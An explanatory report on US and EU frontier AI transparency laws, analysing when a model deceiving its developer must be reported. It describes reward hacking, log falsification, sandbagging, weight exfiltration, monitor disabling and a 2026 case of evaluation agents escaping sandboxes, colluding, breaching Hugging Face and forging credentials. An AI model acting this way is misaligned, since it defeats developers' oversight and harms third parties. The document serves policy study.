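# Statutory reporting of deceptive model behaviour under frontier AI transparency laws

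## The laws, the companies they cover and the terms they use

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that train the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to notify a government agency when certain things go wrong. California enacted the first such law in the United States in 2025. New York and Illinois followed with laws in nearly the same words, and the European Union's AI Act imposes parallel duties. Under certain conditions, all three states require a company to report when its model deceives it to get around the company's controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed.

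The reporting duty addresses the fact that developers can observe model behaviour that outsiders cannot. A developer runs its models in-house, often before release, and keeps the logs. Outsiders get the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges in the summary of its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." Invited outsiders see more, but they cannot always share it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its top-level conclusions about risk and disclose that there had been redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground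 that it could help other AI developers move faster. This happened under a voluntary arrangement with a company that wanted the assessment. A reporting law requires companies to give some of this information to the government, although the company must still notice the behaviour and file the report.

### Scheming, deception, reward hacking and error

Scheming means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides this from the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly as strategic deception in which a model appears aligned with its developer's aims during training but pursues other objectives once in use. The report discusses scheming alongside reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in its objective to get the reward without achieving the intended purpose.

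A hypothetical case shows how these terms differ. A developer asks a model to make a program faster without breaking its tests. The model misreads a function, breaks it and reports that everything works. This is an ordinary error, because the report is false but the model did nothing to make anyone believe it. Suppose instead that the model rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. This is reward hacking, and the rewritten tests may be plainly visible in the log. If the model also deletes the log entry, or leaves the change out of its summary so that reviewers will miss it, its behaviour is deceptive. It still may not be scheming, because the concealment may serve only the score on this one task. Scheming implies that the concealment serves an unintended goal, for instance when a model works normally wherever it detects monitoring and differently elsewhere.

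These distinctions are hard to draw in practice, because investigators work from logs and outputs, and a misleading summary can come from carelessness as easily as from concealment. None of the three state laws uses the word "scheming". They refer to "deceptive techniques" without defining the term, so a company does not have to prove a lasting hidden goal before the reporting duty applies. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described growing evidence of both scheming and reward hacking, and signs that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. They judged the effects benign at that time but thought they might foreshadow harm.

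### From a veto to three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in September 2024. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) recounts that critics objected that the bill created new liability for harms caused by AI, required developers to build in a way to shut their models down, and made cloud computing companies check who their customers were. Newsom then asked a group of experts for "workable guardrails" (Governor of California, 2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, whose work became the California Report of June 2025.

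The report endorsed no bill. Its "trust but verify" approach was to rely on what companies know about their own technology and build in ways for others to check it. Bommasani and colleagues cited tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research on their products, and energy companies, which documented climate risks internally while misrepresenting critical data in public. They added that they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies. They also argued that because evidence is thin, officials who act early may adopt useless measures, while waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Adverse event reporting is attractive under these conditions because it produces evidence without dictating what a company may build.

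Within weeks State Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, used the report to expand a more modest bill on whistleblowers and public computing. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes a version that would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General. The final act sends them to Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits and, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins, set a significantly higher bar for what counts as a reportable incident than earlier drafts had. In their view, the higher bar means less work for companies but also less information for governments trying to address future harms.

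The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that explain why reporting had to be compulsory. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, and the legislature concluded that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. It also wanted authorities to learn of emerging dangers in time to "monitor, assess, and respond". Cal OES can review a report and pass it on, but its ability to respond is limited because the act gives it no power to restrict or halt a model. New York's legislators borrowed the finding but kept only "monitor", which is closer to what an agency can do with a report.

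New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the original bill's definition of a reportable safety incident included any event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The bill also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it after the legislature agreed to changes. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former level, according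 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original wording could have covered many kinds of near miss, meaning events that revealed a danger without causing harm, but the amended law covers only deception by the model.

Illinois adopted the same definitions in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Capitol News Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker presented the act as part of a national framework that states would build because Congress had not.

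The European Union started with a general AI statute, the AI Act. The Act covers providers of general-purpose models, its term for foundation models, and places extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Code of Practice sets out how a provider can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that declines must show compliance with the Act in another way.

| Instrument | Legal force | Dates | Who receives incident reports |
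|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Binding statute | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Binding statute | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Binding statute | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
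| AI Act (EU) | Binding regulation | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Code of Practice (EU) | Voluntary | Published July 2025 | The AI Office |

California's is therefore the only one of the three state reporting duties already in operation, but its future is uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers describe an executive order in which President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and they consider the New York and California acts prime targets. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports a bipartisan draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, while requiring large developers to disclose catastrophic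 risks under federal rules. Meanwhile, California is moving toward stricter regulation. In September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems acting outside their developers' control, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the rules revived the shutdown idea from the bill he had vetoed. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, his proposal of 18 November would give the state emergency authority to shut AI systems down and make outside oversight mandatory.

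### Which models and companies fall under the laws

All three state laws define a foundation model as one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained a frontier model or started to train one. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

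Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Only large developers, those above the revenue threshold, must publish a safety framework, and only they face a civil penalty if they fail to report. The definitions exclude companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model. New York's act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

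Computing power is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, but it tracks danger poorly. When Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025, outside analysts believed that only a few models had passed 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. They also warned that more efficient methods could put capable and risky models below the line. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives one reason. Initial training on large datasets used to take 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, and increasing it reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now gain much of their progress from distillation, synthetic data and later training on reasoning, and regulators often leave out the compute these methods use. The state definitions include reinforcement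 learning but do not mention the computing used to produce synthetic data or to run the larger model from which a smaller one is distilled.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If Anthropic counts operations as the statutes do, these models are not legally frontier models, and no state could require a report if one of them deceived the company. California and Illinois only "encourage" reports about models below the threshold. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. An outsider relying on those estimates could have wrongly concluded that the reporting duty applied to a model.

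SB 53 addresses part of this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's definitions still fit frontier AI. It must consider whether people outside the company could verify which models are covered. The department must recommend changes to the legislature but cannot change the threshold itself.

The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The European Commission can also designate models below it as posing systemic risk. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would thus have systemic-risk duties under EU law but no duty to report under California's.

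### Catastrophic risk

The state laws reserve most of their obligations for catastrophic risk, and their test for deceptive behaviour depends on the same term. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, so two accidents that each injure 30 people do not add up to one catastrophe. Lost share value does not count as damage. The model must also do one of the following:

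- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Legislators excluded risks arising from information already publicly accessible in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

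Evading control is the item closest to deception. It does not require a weapon or a crime, but it does require the link to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. A model that hides a file from its monitors has arguably begun to evade control. Whether a catastrophe could foreseeably result is a separate judgement, and the developer is the first to make it.

### From behaviour to enforcement

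The process from deceptive behaviour to enforcement has seven steps. First, a model behaves deceptively, perhaps in training or while staff use it for their own work. Someone at the company then discovers it. Staff decide whether the event meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident, and they need not involve anyone outside the company. If they decide that it does, the company files a report with Cal OES or its counterpart in another state. Officials review the report and may pass it to other parts of government. Little is then published, because all three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, though California's legislature and governor will receive an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from 2027. Finally, the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that failed to report, but must first learn of the incident from another source.

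## When deception by a model becomes a reportable incident

When staff find that a model has hidden something from them, they must decide whether the event is a critical safety incident. In SB 53 the California Legislature gave that term four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury (weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model);
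- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a frontier model against its developer, under several conditions.

The first three categories require harm. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer has no duty under SB 53 to report the theft. The EU's AI Act also defines its reportable events by their consequences. Only the deception clause can apply when no one has been harmed.

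The clause applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. The model must also act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour within "the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" does not count. An event must meet all of these conditions to be reportable under the clause.

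New York and Illinois use the same text as California. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, repeats California's four categories word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* has the same list and opens the deception clause the same way. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* summarises the rest of the Illinois clause, including the evaluation exclusion and the risk test. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the signed act closely follows the definitions in the two earlier laws.

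California and New York legislators also left "controls", "monitoring" and "evaluation" undefined. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules "as needed". Cal OES has no broad rulemaking power, so New York may define some of these terms first.

### How legislators narrowed the definition

The definition was originally much broader. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill as it stood on 8 July. That version had no risk test, and developers would have had to report any deception meant to subvert their controls or monitoring, unless it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it. At the hearing stage, the bill's author also agreed to add a fifth category, which would have required a report whenever a model first reached a danger threshold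 the developer had set.

The definition was in its final form by 5 September. PolicyRisk's legislative tracker, *California SB 53*, lists printed versions of the bill from 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, so legislators made the changes within about seven weeks.

| Category | Bill of 8 July 2025 | Committee amendments of 16 July | Text of 5 September, later enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to, or changes to or removal of, model weights | Any unauthorised case | No change | Only if death or bodily injury results |
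| Catastrophic risk materialises | Any resulting harm | No change | No change |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Death, bodily injury or property damage or loss | Only death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | No risk test | No change | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold | Not included | Included | Not included |

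The committee explained the cuts in a second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September. The cuts were meant "to address opposition concerns", and one of the listed changes limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, lists the same change among recent amendments. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a commentary published after the signing, also traces the words "death or bodily injury" to these late changes. Neither legislative analysis includes a separate reason for the new risk test in the deception clause.

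In a July letter, Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected to "highly abstract risks, such as the evasion of human control". It feared that companies would face investigation over what a model might enable rather than what it had demonstrably done. Also in July, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote to ask legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" from the incident definitions.

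The harm requirement answers that complaint, since an injury is fairly easy to verify, but the risk test answers it less clearly. Engineers could have applied the July wording of the deception clause largely from their logs, whereas the enacted wording also requires them to judge whether what they found changes the odds of a mass-casualty event. In September the trade groups themselves objected that the standard for protected whistleblowing, a neighbouring provision that also depends on catastrophic risk, was "inherently subjective".

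The cuts also made early warning depend more on the deception clause. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described the aim of reporting as catching potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". The other three categories do little to serve that aim because they apply only after someone has been harmed.

### Deceptive techniques

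"Deceptive" can describe what a model does or what it is trying to do. On a conduct reading, a model uses a deceptive technique if its output would lead the people or software monitoring it to a false conclusion. On an intent reading, the model must also have intended the output to mislead. The choice of reading determines whether many ordinary cases count as deception. A coding model that says it passed tests it never ran has misled its developer, but the cause may be the same kind of error that leads models to invent citations.

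The wording of the deception clause can support arguments both for and against requiring intent. "To subvert" normally implies a purpose, and a "technique" is normally something one uses for an end. The California Legislature also defined an AI model as a system that may have "explicit or implicit objectives", which at least allows for objectives that nobody wrote down. But the definition of catastrophic risk openly borrows a human standard of guilt by covering certain conduct that would be a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human", and the deception clause has no such comparison. A lawyer for the state could therefore argue that a developer cannot escape the duty to report by pointing out that nobody can prove what a model intends.

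In practice a developer would probably have to infer purpose from a pattern of behaviour. One missing log entry may be a fault, but a fault is hard to accept as the explanation for forty missing entries, all for commands the model had no permission to run. Written reasoning by the model about avoiding detection would also be evidence of purpose, as would falsifying only the records that reviewers read. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make sure their internal processes can draw a similar distinction, between a "technical bug" and a critical safety incident.

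In New York, the duty to report begins, at the latest, when a developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California's act refers only to "discovering" an incident, so a developer there that has strong suspicions but has not finished investigating has some room to argue that it has not yet discovered one.

The clause does not require the model to act on its own initiative. Suppose a user asks a model to encode its answers so that the developer's misuse filter will not recognise them, and the model complies. Read literally, the clause covers this, because the model used deception against the developer's monitoring, even though it did so at the user's request. A developer could reply that the legislature was concerned with models that escape control, and that this is ordinary misuse by a person. This reading seems to fit the text less well, although most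 such cases would fail the risk test anyway.

### Against the developer, to subvert controls or monitoring

A model's deception is reportable only if it is directed at the company that trained the model. Deception of a user or a third party does not qualify, however serious. This limit appears deliberate, since the definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading the control of its "developer or user", while the deception clause mentions only the developer.

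Requiring that the model deceive its developer leaves out a large share of actual use. A bank might run a frontier model on its own systems, with its own monitoring, and catch the model falsifying records to evade that monitoring. The bank's discovery is not a critical safety incident unless the model also deceived the developer, even if the developer learns of it and regards it as a warning about its model. The developer's internal use is different because its employees are the users, and a model that misleads them about its work misleads the developer.

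Deceiving an outside tester may or may not count as deceiving the developer. If a developer hires a firm to test a model and the model deceives the firm, the developer could argue that it was not itself deceived. The state could answer that the firm was acting for the developer, which relied on the results. A contract that makes the tests part of the developer's safety process would support the state's argument.

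The deception must also serve "to subvert the controls or monitoring". Controls presumably include access permissions, isolated environments that confine a model, and ways to shut it down. Monitoring presumably includes logs, human review and checks by other AI models. A large developer's published safety framework is further evidence of what these terms cover, because SB 53 requires it to describe how the company manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. It would be awkward for a company to call something an oversight mechanism there and later deny that it was a control.

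The wording excludes two kinds of behaviour. The first is openly ignoring a restriction. If an agent announces that it will bypass a blocked connection and then does so, the company has a control failure, possibly a dangerous one, but the agent has not used deception. The second is deception unrelated to oversight. A model that invents a source in a research memo may deceive its developer without affecting any control.

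It is less clear whether the model's attempt must succeed. "Uses deceptive techniques … to subvert" most naturally describes an aim, so a model that tries to hide a file and fails could still meet this element. A developer might argue that nothing was subverted if its monitor caught the model at once. The July analysis does not resolve the point, but the committee wanted to learn of potential harms before they escalate, which favours counting failed attempts.

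### The evaluation exclusion

Developers test for deception by giving models an opportunity to deceive. They might make it possible for a model to turn off its monitor, tell the model that it will soon be replaced, and record what it does. The evaluation exclusion, which was already in the July bill, keeps such results out of the reporting system. A practical argument for the exclusion is that, without it, the company that tested hardest for deception would file the most reports, and its competitors would have a reason to test less.

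The exclusion nevertheless removes the kind of evidence that made legislators worry about deception. In its July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described several examples, none of which would clearly require a report today. OpenAI's GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it was a person with impaired vision, to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. A model due for replacement copied itself onto the computer intended for its successor. Other models tried to cheat at chess, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. The committee acknowledged that all of this happened in research settings. GPT-4 lied to a worker, not its developer, and researchers had built the replacement scenario to see whether models would scheme.

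In the phrase "designed to elicit this behavior", "this behavior" most naturally means the use of deceptive techniques against the developer. On that reading, the exclusion does not cover tests of other abilities, and unexpected deception during such a test can be reportable. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers any test meant to provoke dangerous conduct, since companies often look for several kinds of misbehaviour at once. But the legislature did not exclude all evaluations, although it could have.

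A model that reward hacks during training, by learning to fool the software that scores its work, has deceived part of the developer's oversight. The training tasks probably fall outside the exclusion because their purpose is to teach the model, not to elicit deception, even though they measure performance and could be called evaluations.

Developers and regulators could also disagree about where an evaluation ends. The exclusion covers deception in the "context" of the test, which suggests more than the test questions alone. Suppose a model disables a dummy monitor, as the test invites it to, then alters the real logs that engineers keep of the exercise. A regulator could treat the second act as separate from the evaluation, because only the dummy monitor was meant to be a target.

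A plan written before a test began is the best evidence of the test's purpose. Companies that keep dated test plans can show that an evaluation was designed to look for deception. Without such a plan, a developer could be tempted to describe a test more broadly after seeing what the model did, and an outsider would find it difficult to prove that the description had changed. The exclusion covers only behaviour during the test, so if engineers discover a deceptive behaviour in an evaluation and then find it in ordinary work logs, the instances in the logs can still be reportable.

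### Materially increased catastrophic risk

The last element is the most demanding, and its wording can be read in two ways. Under the first reading, the behaviour must itself raise the risk, for example if the model disabled a safeguard against a cyberattack. Under the second, the behaviour must be evidence that the risk is higher than people had thought. A model caught falsifying a trivial log may not have increased any risk, but it may have shown that it is willing and able to hide things, which would matter a great deal in a more sensitive setting.

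Commentators have paraphrased the clause both ways, perhaps without noticing the difference. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* refers to deceptive behaviour "that increases catastrophic risks", while McDermott describes behaviour that "shows" an increased risk. McDermott's verb is closer to the statute's "demonstrates". Treating the behaviour as evidence of risk also fits the legislature's stated purpose of keeping public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", since a near miss is useful mainly for what it reveals. But a company can reasonably argue that "demonstrates" requires more than a worrying sign.

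Whether risk has increased depends on the baseline, and one possible baseline is the company's own most recent risk assessment for the model. Large developers, at least, would have this in writing, because they must summarise their assessments when they release a model. But a company that had assumed its model might deceive it would then have less to report than one that had assumed its model was honest, because it would learn little from catching the model doing so. A company might also not have to report a second identical incident, because the first would already have raised the baseline.

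Another option is to compare the danger the model posed with the danger it would have posed if it had behaved honestly. That avoids rewarding pessimistic assessments but requires the company to estimate something it never observed. A third baseline comes from the California Report, which urged policymakers to consider "marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds beyond existing technologies such as search engines. The trade groups wanted the definitions to follow that standard. But the report proposed it for deciding which dangers a law should address, and it is poorly suited to assessing a single event inside a company.

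"Materially" also needs a scale. In an invented example, a company puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from internal use of a model at 1 in 100,000, then revises it to 1 in 20,000 after discovering hidden log deletions. The company could honestly call the change large, because the risk is five times as high, or tiny, because it has risen by only 0.004 percentage points. Real estimates would be far less exact. Because "catastrophic risk" already means a "foreseeable and material risk", the company could also maintain that the chance was immaterial before and after, and that there was no catastrophic risk to increase.

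The enacted definition counts only harm from a single incident. The July bill also covered damage from a "scheme, or course of conduct", but trade groups complained that this vastly expanded the bill's scope, and the final text omits it. Deception often consists of many small concealments over weeks, which meet the test only if a developer or regulator can connect them to one potential catastrophic event.

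Perhaps the most effective argument against reporting is that the safeguards worked. If a monitor caught the model, the company can say that the risk is under control. This argument has some force when the company was relying on that monitor and it caught the behaviour immediately. It is much weaker when an engineer found the deception by accident three months later, because the company has then learned both that the model deceives and that its monitoring missed it.

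### Five hypothetical cases

The following cases are invented. In each, the model is above the computing threshold, nobody has been injured, and the developer has discovered the behaviour. The entries are interpretations of the statutory text, whose meaning no court has settled.

| Illustration | Deceptive technique? | Against the developer? | To subvert controls or monitoring? | Outside an excluded evaluation? | Materially increased catastrophic risk? | Probable result |
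|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent falsifies its logs during internal use | Yes, unless it malfunctioned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Depends on the risk test |
| A model underperforms on purpose in a capability test | Yes, if the developer can show hidden ability | Yes, in an in-house test | Disputed | Probably | Probably, if the ability is dangerous enough | Arguably reportable |
| A model lies to a customer | Yes | No | No | Yes | Makes no difference | Not reportable |
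| A model disables a monitor in a test built to tempt it | Only if it hides or disguises the act | Yes | Yes | No | Makes no difference | Not reportable |
| A model copies its weights and conceals the copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably reportable |

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair some internal software, and the agent runs a command without permission, then deletes the record of it. Once the company had ruled out a malfunction, lawyers would have little to argue about on the first four elements, but they could disagree completely about risk. The company would say that the agent acted to finish the repair and that this could not lead to 50 deaths. A regulator would ask what else the agent could access. If it has access to the systems that secure the company's most dangerous models, its willingness to erase records looks much more serious.

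Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help design a biological weapon. The model scores poorly, but further training on a few examples raises its score far more than those examples could explain. The developer concludes that the model was hiding its ability, which is known as sandbagging. A low score might lead the developer to release the model with weaker safeguards, so the state could say that sandbagging subverts controls. The developer could reply that a test is only a measurement, not a control. It could also invoke the evaluation exclusion, but the test was meant to elicit knowledge of biology, not deception. The exclusion would apply if the developer ran the test specifically to look for sandbagging.

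If a model falsely tells a customer that it has checked a payment system for security flaws, it has deceived the customer but not its developer, however harmful the lie. That could change if the model also disguised the exchange to get past the developer's monitoring. If the customer's system later failed on a catastrophic scale, the second category of incident might apply, because that category requires harm but not deception.

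In a hypothetical test, researchers tell a model that a monitor will prevent it from finishing its task, and they leave the monitor's configuration file where the model can edit it. The model disables the monitor and denies having done so. The evaluation exclusion most clearly covers this kind of situation. Lawyers could still disagree about whether it applies if the researchers had designed the exercise to measure coding skill and noticed the unprotected file only afterwards.

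A model helping with internal research might copy its own weights to a server that the developer does not monitor and label the file as a routine backup. Evading the developer's control is one of the listed routes to catastrophic risk, and a working copy beyond the developer's reach would make that route considerably more plausible. The developer's best defence for not reporting would be that the copy could not run, or that the server was still inside its network. That defence might not have mattered under the July bill, because unauthorised removal of the weights would have been reportable with or without deception, and the deception would have been reportable without a risk test. Under the enacted text, if nobody is hurt, the developer must report the incident only if it judges that the copy demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk.

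## The Hugging Face breach as a test of the definition

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share models and datasets. The attack injured nobody, so the only category of critical safety incident that could plausibly apply was deception of the developer. A California official told legislators in August that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. He spoke before METR and OpenAI published detailed accounts of what the agents had done, and some of the evidence in those accounts is directly relevant to the wording of the deception clause.

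### The evaluation and the escape

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. In each task, an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions told agents to use only that flaw and warned that they would fail if they got in any other way. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. These tasks were unintentionally impossible, and METR found that the agents given them were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat.

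In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it ran the test without the safety filters that normally block high-risk hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It confined the agents to sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with no direct internet access, but they could still fetch software packages through an internal service. Agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet.

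METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with safeguards. OpenAI never planned to release the research model, but SB 53 also covers unreleased models.

### The message board and the attack

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the package service let agents see traces of one another's activity. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task used the service to post a request for help, and others answered. METR found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board. Agents assigned work to one another, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but might help the others.

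Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They did not rely on this because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and assumed that a scoring program would examine the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained improperly. They spent days trying to defeat this check, but OpenAI had not set one up. METR understands that the agents could have earned a perfect score just by submitting the flags.

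This effort led them to Hugging Face to look for data that would show how the scorer worked. They used login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, together with flaws in the platform's software. About 700 agents joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

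Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal test answers. METR concluded that learning about the scorer was the stronger motive, although many agents looked for answers too. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR searched for agents that had thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

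Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its models on 20 July and announced the next day that they had carried it out.

### The falsified activity records

OpenAI keeps a transcript of each agent's reasoning, commands and results. Some agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear evidence of such falsification in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent of those it examined. One transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had replaced both the command and its result.

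All the falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests like this one. It saw no agent use the technique to hide a long series of actions or manage to erase anything already in its transcript. The preparations also stayed visible, so a careful reader could tell that an agent could now falsify what came next. But METR's automated search missed some instances, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

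The agents' purpose matters for the legal analysis. Wherever METR found an agent reasoning about changing its transcript, the stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. Agents seldom wrote about hiding from people, and much more often about getting past automated security checks, including OpenAI's own. METR's examples include disguising stolen credentials so that a scanner would not recognise them, and faking the "health checks" that OpenAI's infrastructure ran. METR thought these efforts were short-sighted, since they were mostly aimed at removing whatever was blocking the agents' next step.

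This evidence has limits that METR accepted in advance. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Because that model had taken part in the incident, they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI chose the period they studied, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

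METR also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise had spread, or how competently the company had investigated it. The agreement excluded all events after 13 July, as well as earlier incidents in training, where agents had been using improvised message boards since May.

### The events of 19 July

Six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out, other agents broke into OpenAI's own research computers. The only detailed account comes from OpenAI. Agents in one sandbox used a recently published flaw in the operating system to take control of the machine they were running on, and from there reached connected systems.

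In a separate evaluation on the same day, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to forge administrator credentials, which the service accepted. That day, agents gained access to the software that manages OpenAI's research computing clusters and to credentials for several other internal services. Agents also created network entry points that may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's infrastructure to the internet.

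OpenAI treats these events as separate from the Hugging Face attack because they did not contribute to it. That is true, but the two are connected, since the agents that forged the credentials relied on material from the earlier activity. Treating them separately may even strengthen the case for reporting under SB 53, because the target on 19 July was the developer itself, whereas most of the damage in the earlier attack fell on another company.

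### The official reading

On 10 August two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committees the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. In the words Pho quotes, Snow did not say which part of the definition the breach failed to meet. "Threshold" suggests he meant the requirements about harm and risk, but he could also have meant the evaluation exclusion.

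At the hearing, John Lindsay of OpenAI promised a full report once the company had finished investigating (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Cal OES therefore gave its view while OpenAI was still establishing the facts.

Outside lawyers had been less certain. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of LawAI, a research institute on AI law, applied the deception clause to what was then known. They concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it was unclear whether the clause covered the breach. They thought the breach might meet one or more of the clause's elements but doubted that it met them all.

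| Date in 2026 | Disclosure or legal reading |
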